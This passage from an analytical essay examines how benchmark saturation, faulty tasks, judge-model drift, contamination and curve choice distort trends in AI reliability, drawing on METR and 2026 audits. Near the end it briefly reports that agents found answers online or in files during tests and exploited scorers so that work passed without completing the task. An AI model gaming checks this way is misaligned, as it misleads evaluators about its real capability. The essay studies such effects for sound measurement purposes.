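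The researchers would run models from 2023 onwards on these tasks, using the same test software for all of them. Older models are essential because testing a new suite only on new models would show how reliable they are now, but not how reliability has changed. Companies withdraw their models, as METR found in January, so models with downloadable weights would be the most dependable for long-term comparison.

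If the doubling time on the random sample matched METR's, task selection would have little effect on the rate of improvement, though it could still affect the level. If it were longer, the difference would show how much faster models improve on the kind of task that benchmark builders prefer. The sample would have to be large, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the uncertainty that METR has with about 230 tasks would take more than 900.

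## What can still be learned when a benchmark is nearly solved

Adding tasks reduces the error in a trend, but each task contributes less as the model nears a perfect score. On the logistic curve, a small gain in ability changes the success rate p by p × (1 − p) times that gain, which is very little when p is close to 1.

Chance variation in the score also shrinks near the top, but not fast enough to compensate. If n equally difficult tasks give independent results, then:

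standard error of ability = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

standard error of the failure rate = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a test of 500 tasks, the formulas give:

| Success rate | Error in ability (log-odds) | Error in failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.4 |

When a model scores 99%, the error in the estimate of its ability is five times as large as at 50%, and matching the precision at 50% would take 25 times as many tasks. The test still measures the failure rate on its own kind of task to within about one percentage point. It is therefore less useful for ranking models by ability, but it can still help someone decide whether to check every result, which depends on the failure rate.

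*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a repaired set of 642 software tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks, giving a 95% interval of 98.4 to 99.8% for its success rate, and Claude Fable 5.1 failed six, giving 98.0 to 99.6%. The intervals largely overlap, so the results can't rank the two models, but they do show that both probably fail no more than about 2% of such tasks. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one would take roughly 2,300 tasks.

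Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the easy ones stop separating models first. As a benchmark ages, fewer of its tasks therefore distinguish the leading models. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, scores range from 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set, but from 52.9% to 98.0% on the 51 tasks labeled Hard.

### How common saturation is

Estimates of how many benchmarks are saturated depend on how saturation is defined. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a threshold of 80% and finds that at least one model family has passed it on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. A system at 80% still fails one task in five, so passing this threshold is weak evidence of reliability.

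Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions instead. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest that seems achievable on the benchmark. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may separate the field again. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks and calculated an index for each from its five best models:

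R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

However, the index tests only the first condition. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would also produce an index of 1. On some of the 29 benchmarks, models may have stopped improving without solving the benchmark.

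The count also depends on an unusual choice in calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 10,000 questions. Under the usual formula, the scores are six standard errors apart and the index is practically zero. With the square root, 100, the gap is 0.6 standard errors and the index is 0.70, just enough to count as high. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the benchmarks' order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five.

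When the researchers considered all the factors together, the most consistent predictors of a benchmark's saturation were greater age and fewer questions. The result for number of questions follows partly from the formula, since a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error and so a lower index. The raw age trend is modest and not statistically significant, with 43% of benchmarks up to two years old saturated and 55% of those over five. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

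### The ceiling of METR's suite

Percentage scores bunch together near the maximum, as they did on MMLU, but a time horizon has no maximum. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data no longer set a firm upper limit on its horizon, so the interval around the estimate widens. This is why Claude Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Small errors in the analysis also matter more for such models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

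In May, METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. Five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR called measurements in this range unstable, according to The Decoder. Five tasks are too few to reliably distinguish even quite different success rates. A model that can do half of all such tasks has a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, and a model that can do 80% of them has a 26% chance of solving three or fewer. Repeating each task six times, as METR does, helps little because runs on the same task tend to have the same result.

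A time horizon reported as "at least 16 hours" can still be included in a trend if the fit treats it as a lower limit. Plotting the model at exactly 16 hours would understate growth if its true horizon were longer. Leaving the model out would also understate growth if its true horizon lay above the trend line.

Adding longer tasks lets a benchmark measure more capable models, but timing people on those tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

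### Wrong answers and broken tasks

As real failures become rare, a growing share of recorded failures comes from wrong answer keys, vague instructions and defective checks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks by reading every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. One removed question mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

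Such faults caused 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, but only 10% on Winograd, which tests what pronouns refer to. Readers therefore can't assume that the last few failures on an old test are all noise or all real mistakes by the models.

Difficult benchmarks are harder to check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* and *HLE-Verified* (2026) report faults in three of them. The table also includes OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified.

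| Benchmark | Auditor or audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4% of 138 audited tasks faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 tasks broken |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Errors in 42% of problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | *HLE-Verified* | Of 2,500 questions, 668 verified as they stood, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks were ones o3 did not solve consistently, where faults are most likely. The faulty tasks among them make up about 16% of the full 500. For SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 tasks, more than twice as many as OpenAI considered broken, but for 223 of those, the only task-specific change was to the grading files.

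*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, from 13% of mathematics tasks to 42% of safety tasks. Some flags are probably false alarms. In a check with an older model on Terminal-Bench 2, 58% of the findings fully matched faults that the maintainers had fixed, although some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. Removing flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking.

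Benchmark builders also copy errors when they reuse questions from older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to uncorrected errors in the source datasets. Its statistical method for finding wrong labels was correct for 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious.

### How wrong marks hide an improvement

Suppose 2% of a benchmark's items count as failures whatever the system does. If e is that share and f is the true failure rate on the sound items, then:

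recorded failure rate = e + (1 − e) × f

The table shows a system whose true failure rate falls fourfold twice in a row.

| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures caused by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.96% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 2.49% | 80% |
| 0.125% | 2.12% | 94% |

The first fourfold improvement lowers the recorded rate by a factor of only 1.6, and the second barely changes it. A forecaster who extended the recorded trend after the first improvement would expect 1.6% next. This test cannot record a rate that low, because faulty items alone produce an error floor of 2%. Yet 1.6% is still more than ten times the system's true failure rate at that point. This floor comes entirely from the test, though systems may also have floors of their own.

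Subtracting an estimate of the share of faulty items is a poor substitute for fixing them, because a small error in the estimate can greatly change the result. With a recorded error rate of 2.49%, the true rate would be 1.0% if 1.5% of the items were faulty and 0.2% if 2.3% were, a fivefold difference.

Checks that accept wrong work distort the trend less. If they accept any work on 5% of tasks, true failure rates of 2% and 0.5% appear as 1.9% and 0.475%, so the first is still four times the second. But these checks make a system look more reliable than it is, and an auditor who reads only the failed attempts won't find them. Of the 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, 33 had inadequate tests, including one whose tests accepted a data cache that never returned anything.

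### Retiring a solved test or repairing it

Vendrow and colleagues describe how developers tend to adopt a benchmark when models score below 50% and drop it when scores level off at around 90 to 95%. A series of such benchmarks shows how models improve through the middle range of scores but not what happens near the top. No chart shows whether the failure rate on an easy kind of task later falls from 5% to 0.5% or stays at 5%. For a company that gives a system 10,000 such tasks a month, the difference is 450 failures a month.

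Results on hard tasks are no substitute for results on the rest, because a system can do better on the hard tasks and still fail more often on the others. On the 51 Hard tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58.8%. Subtracting those tasks from the full results shows that Sonnet 5 failed about 6% of the other 591 and Gemini about 2%. A chart based on the Hard tasks alone would rank Sonnet 5 higher, even though it failed about three times as often on the rest. The two systems used different scaffolds, and the way the Hard tasks were selected may have counted against Gemini, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

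The strongest reason to retire a test is that neither its failures nor its successes can be trusted. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If about 16% of its tasks are faulty, those tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions, so part of the gain might come from memorization. Developers who kept competing on that score would be spending effort on the test's defects.

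A replacement benchmark can have the same defects, though. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, frontier scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that each replacement also takes work to write the test, get developers to adopt it and agree on standards.

Repairing a benchmark may take less work than replacing it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-Bench Pro's flagged tasks, about as long as two and a half attempts at a 160-hour task. When they revised a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

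A clean test also makes the few remaining failures worth investigating. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. When they generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Users can guard against a specific fault like this, but they couldn't identify it from a score of 98% alone.

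The better policy is to drop a solved test from headline rankings but keep running a repaired version on new models. Its maintainers would report how many tasks were attempted and how many failed, and add new easy tasks over time. The test has to be large to show that a failure rate is very low, even if a model makes no mistakes. When a model fails none of n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 642 clean tasks would therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% would require a perfect score on about 3,000.

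## Whether graders and test questions stay the same over time

A repaired benchmark can extend a trend only if the same work keeps getting the same mark and the models haven't already seen the answers. No program can check an essay or a research proposal, so benchmark builders often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's output. It receives the task, the answer and a rubric, and returns a score or a pass-or-fail verdict. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a different rubric can cause *judge drift*, a change over time in how a grader marks the same work.

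### How grading errors enter a failure rate

A judge can pass bad work or fail good work. Its detection rate is the share of true failures it marks as failures, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true successes it marks as failures:

reported failures = true failures × detection rate + true successes × false-alarm rate

Suppose a system fails 10% of its tasks and never changes. The old grader detects 90% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of successes as failures, so the reported failure rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%. A new grader detects 70% of failures and wrongly marks 1% of successes as failures, so the reported rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 7.9%. A chart of these rates would show failures dropping by more than a quarter.

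A judge that never changes also distorts the trend. If the system's true failure rate dropped from 10% to 1%, the rate measured with the old judge would fall from 10.8% to 2.9%, so a tenfold improvement would look less than fourfold. As with faulty test items, false alarms put a floor under the measured rate, while missed failures shrink every reported rate by the same proportion.

Constant grading errors can shift the level of a trend, and false alarms also flatten its slope. Replacing the judge adds a sudden step, which changes the slope of any line fitted across it but not of a line fitted only to the new judge's results.

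### How far marks move between versions

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much larger shifts than the one in this example. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. A rating of 3 or 4 on a four-point scale counted as an acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than that of Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. On 60 papers, Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate was 53 points lower than that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

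On a smaller sample of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human reviews favored acceptance. Running the same version twice changed the accept-or-reject decision on at most five papers.

The instructions also affect some versions' ratings more than others. When Guo replaced the long system prompt of Anthropic's command-line program with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate fell from 82% to 57%, but none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions get accepted widened the gap between them to 79 points.

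To find the source of the drift, Guo removed the scores from each version's written reviews and had models rate the remaining criticism. The acceptance rate was 35 points lower with Opus 5.5's criticism than with Opus 4.6's, even when an OpenAI model did the rating. After both sets of criticism were rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. The OpenAI model found support in the papers for similar shares of the weaknesses in each set (83% and 87%). The newer judge therefore seems to notice more real faults. If better judges usually did this, switching to them would make progress look slower than it was.

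Newer judges aren't always harsher, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of older and newer open-weight judges on research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it changed 59% of the top-30% selection. It could still list defects that separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but its scores no longer reflected them. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores and left the older Mistral model's scores unchanged.

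Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If all the marks shift but the ranking of the answers stays the same, recalibration is enough. If the ranking changes, the old answers need to be marked again. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score shouldn't be used for that marking at all.

Marks can also change while a study is in progress. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge's labels changed when it re-marked 150 answers a day after the first round, although the researchers had altered nothing. A Claude judge repeated 95.3% of its decisions on the main question. The researchers then settled on one version of the Gemini software and re-marked samples from the affected comparisons on a single day.

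Some grader replacements have little effect, as when Artificial Analysis changed graders in August 2026. A forecaster therefore has to measure the effect of each replacement instead of assuming a typical size.

### Agreement with human experts

Developers often choose a judge by how well its marks correlate with those of people, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the judge is as strict as they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it.

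All five changes of version or model generation in the study shifted the average mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average was 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4.6's was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for grading would have seen marks fall sharply even if the quality of students' work had stayed the same.

Two trained people marked a set of English essays, and their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale. The most lenient and the harshest models were 15 to 33% apart. Marking an essay several times with the same model made the result more stable but did not remove this bias.

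Models can be better at ranking work than at applying a standard to it. In Guo's study, Opus 5.5's ranking of 99 papers correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer, though the interval for the difference just includes zero. But Opus 5.5 also rated 7 of 12 award-winning papers 1 or 2, so its threshold for acceptance was a poor guide to what experts value. A failure rate depends on that threshold, so a model that ranks work well can still produce an inaccurate failure rate.

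### Correcting the marks

If the judge's two error rates are known, the grading formula can be solved for the true failure rate:

true failures = (reported failures − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the new judge in the earlier example, this gives (7.9 − 1) / (70 − 1) = 10%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

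To estimate those rates, people have to mark a sample of the answers that the judge has marked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge marks 70% of wrong answers as wrong and 90% of right answers as right. Getting an interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 human-marked answers, however many the judge marks.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose people test the old judge, which has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, on 100 confirmed successes and 100 confirmed failures. Under the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, the corrected failure rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the true rate is 10% or 1%. At a true rate of 1%, reducing the margin to half a point would take nearly 4,000 confirmed successes. People could get the same precision without the judge by marking about 1,500 random answers. The correction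 therefore helps little once a system's failure rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate.

Correcting a new judge's results with the old judge's error rates can make them less accurate. Applying the old rates to the new judge's 7.9% would give 6.7%, which is further from the true 10%. Every new version therefore needs its own human-marked sample, and that sample should resemble the real work. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma judge was clearly harsher on a specially built set of proposals, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on ordinary ones.

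A judge can also have different error rates for different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the gap between judges' detection and false-alarm rates on exam questions with known answers. The gap is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Subject | Gap on Gemma 3's answers | Gap on Qwen 2.5's answers |
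|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Math | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Math | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the average human mark and uses the judge only to reduce random error, but it generally needs human marks for every model compared.

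The table also bears on the worry that judges favor related models. Gemma 4 was worse at telling right biology answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 wrote them than when Qwen did, but so was the unrelated Mistral judge. The answers themselves may therefore explain the difference better than the family connection. Guo's test with an OpenAI model shows that the drop caused by Opus 5.5's criticism didn't depend on Claude models rating their own text. Neither result rules out favoritism elsewhere. A judge that favored its relatives would shift the level of their scores, and it would change the slope of a frontier trend if the leading model came from the judge's family in some periods and not in others.

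### Noticing that the judge has changed

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The current judge regularly re-marks a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The product can't affect those answers, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones must come from the judge. In tests that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new result, raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

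The fixed set can be small if the shift is large. Sunkavalli found that re-marking 20 essays usually revealed four of the five shifts, while the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100. Human marks on 100 essays also removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average. The typical error on single essays across the judges fell only from 191 points to 160, but the average matters more for a trend.

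If benchmark maintainers keep the answers of every system they test, they can avoid a jump in the chart by having each new judge re-mark the whole series. The new judge will still make errors, but every point will come from the same grader. Relying on the old judge is riskier because providers withdraw models. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

### What automatic tests miss

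Automatic tests mark the same work the same way every time if nobody changes the software, but they check only part of what people want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks, and none was usable as it was. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, and none of the four included adequate tests of its own.

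METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models. Most of these fixes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They did not know which fixes came from AI.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. This is the same as using the correction formula with a false-alarm rate of 32% and assuming that maintainers catch every bad fix. After the adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI fixes that pass the tests. On average, the share of tasks completed was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

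Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise their work, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

The study is strong evidence about the level of success but weak evidence about how fast it rose. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the models that led the field at release are counted, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

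The choice of grader also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. If horizons double every 4.7 months, that gap equals about a year of progress. The models' order also depended on the grader. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 by the tests (39 minutes against 35) but a shorter one by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). These horizons are rough estimates because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

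Human graders' standards can also change. METR notes that maintainers may change what they accept as AI writes more of the code they review. A long-running study would need maintainers to review some old fixes again, just as a judge model should regrade old answers.

### Test questions in training data

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, whose code many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their human-written fixes.

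GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning referred to the software's release notes, where that parameter appears. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but its memory tests don't show how much this raised their scores.

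If a model always solves the leaked tasks and the leak is unrelated to difficulty, then:

recorded failure rate = (1 − share of tasks leaked) × true failure rate

The next table compares the effects of leaks and judges on a system whose true failure rate falls from 20% to 10%. The judges are the old and new ones from the earlier example.

| Fault | First result | Second result | Apparent cut in failures | Affects |
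|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% | Nothing |
| Old judge both times | 19.6% | 10.8% | 45% | Level and slope |
| Old judge, then new judge | 19.6% | 7.9% | 60% | Level and slope |
| 30% of tasks leaked both times | 14.0% | 7.0% | 50% | Level |
| Leak grows from 0 to 30% | 20.0% | 7.0% | 65% | Level and slope |

The leakage of a public benchmark into training data probably grows over time. Models released before the benchmark cannot have been trained on it, but later models may have been trained on the questions, the solutions and online discussions of both.

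OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of this contamination, and asked other developers to stop reporting scores on it too. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of broken tasks, not contamination. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination in scores instead of in models' memories. They compared results on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February of that year, with results on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Their test fits:

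log-odds on AIME = α + β × log-odds on MATH-500 + γ × (1 if released after the contest, otherwise 0)

If later models had trained on AIME questions, they should do better on them than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. Across 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of inflated scores but could not rule out a modest effect.

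Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Developers may have improved their training for contest mathematics at about the same time, which could raise γ without any leak. If leaked questions raised scores on both tests equally, the effect could also go unnoticed.

Judge models can also memorize test material. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it labeled as recognized, when about five acceptances were expected. Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 decided papers from their titles alone and was right every time. A judge may therefore grade well-known work by its reputation, so Guo recommends testing judges on papers decided after the judges were trained.

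### METR's comparison with private tasks

Another check is whether a model scores lower when the public tasks are excluded. METR ran this check in March 2026 on the 228 tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It had published 34 of them with solutions: all five from RE-Bench, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and one of the 66 from SWAA. METR asked people not to use the public versions for training.

Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7, as mentioned earlier. This is what one would expect if Opus 4.6 had trained on the public tasks and the other models had not.

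METR thinks there is an innocent explanation. Nearly all of the advantage came from four RE-Bench tasks, in which the model has to improve a piece of machine-learning software as far as it can. Opus 4.5's success rates on these tasks were between 0 and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were between 86 and 100%. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar tasks outside METR's suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones.

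The result matters to forecasters whatever its cause. On the full suite, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks, the factor is only about 1.4, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stays at about five hours. Over the two and a half months between the models, the first factor implies a doubling time of two months and the second implies nearly five. The slope since GPT-4 changes much less because it covers many more doublings.

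### Answers and shortcuts within reach during a test

Agents that can browse the web or read files may find the answers while taking the test. When the group at Princeton University checked its test software for GAIA, it found and closed three such routes. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open. The names of attachment folders revealed that the questions came from GAIA. In many cases, agents had looked up the answers directly on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

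The group also repaired faults that had made the test harder than intended. For example, a missing software component had caused the agent to fail every task with an Excel file. The leaks had raised scores and the missing component had lowered them, so the repairs could have raised or lowered scores overall.

When agents can find the answers to test questions, their success rates rise, and the rate of improvement over time can also change. A file with the answers helps any agent that opens it, but finding a copy online takes some skill at searching. Better agents will probably find more copies, which would make progress look faster. METR had the same problem in its 2025 study, where some runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and it excluded those runs.

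An agent can also exploit the scorer to pass a check without completing the task. This is easier when the tests cover too little of the requested work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers chose tests that covered too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1%. In its 2025 study, METR hid the tests from the agent, so the agent could not easily write code just to satisfy them.

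In the grading formula, such exploits lower the detection rate. If every system uses them equally, they lower the recorded failure rate but leave its proportional decline unchanged. If newer systems are better at finding them, the detection rate falls over time and progress looks faster than it is, even though the test hasn't changed.

Agents could also exploit judge models by revising their work until it gets a high mark. Zhang and Yang looked for this over six rounds of revision and found no moderate or large gains specific to one judge. However, each round started without memory of the earlier ones. An agent that remembers which changes raised its mark might learn more about the judge's weaknesses.

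## Whether a trend at 50% success says anything about 99%

Even with a stable grader and uncontaminated tasks, a 50% time horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR writes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because errors are costly and results are hard to check. METR's chart stops at 80%, so predicting when AI will be reliable enough for such work requires extrapolating to higher success rates as well as later dates.

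### Why METR expects parallel trends

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% ones, but it publishes no 99% horizon because that would take many more short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The January note estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If faults in the tasks kept every model at 98% success, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

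METR's expectation follows from the logistic curve on one condition. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. If β is the same for every model, all horizons grow by the same factor. If newer models have a lower β, the horizons drift apart, and the 99% horizon drifts fastest:

50% horizon / 99% horizon = (50% horizon / 80% horizon)^3.3

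An 80% horizon four times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon about 100 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% horizon ten times shorter implies a 99% horizon about 2,000 times shorter.

The next table applies this to four models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated back from an adjusted figure that METR published in March 2026.

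| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 38 seconds |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 | 19 seconds |

The 50% horizon rose twelvefold, while the implied 99% horizon halved. Opus 4.6 is probably not worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at half-minute tasks. The first three models were tested on the older task suite, and each model's slope is a noisy estimate. But the table shows that a rising 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a rising 99% horizon, even if the logistic curve is correct.

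The parallel between the 50% and 80% trends is also weaker evidence than it appears, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers for each model. According to the January note, better results on tasks a model completes only 20% of the time can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

### Four curves for the same results

Several curves fit METR's data about equally well in the middle and differ at the ends. In the formulas below, t is the time a task takes people. In the first three, h is the 50% horizon.

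| Curve | Chance of success at length t | Length at which the chance is p |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) |
| Constant hazard | 2^(−t/h) | h × log₂(1/p) |
| Weibull | 2^(−(t/h)^k) | h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k) |
| Logistic with an error floor ε | (1 − ε) / (1 + (t/h)^β) | h × ((1 − ε)/p − 1)^(1/β), if p is below 1 − ε |

The constant-hazard curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. The agent's success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be the half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an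 agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Success rates would fall exponentially with task length if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. An exponential curve has one adjustable number, where the logistic has two, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's 2025 results roughly as well. On this curve, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take two more years.

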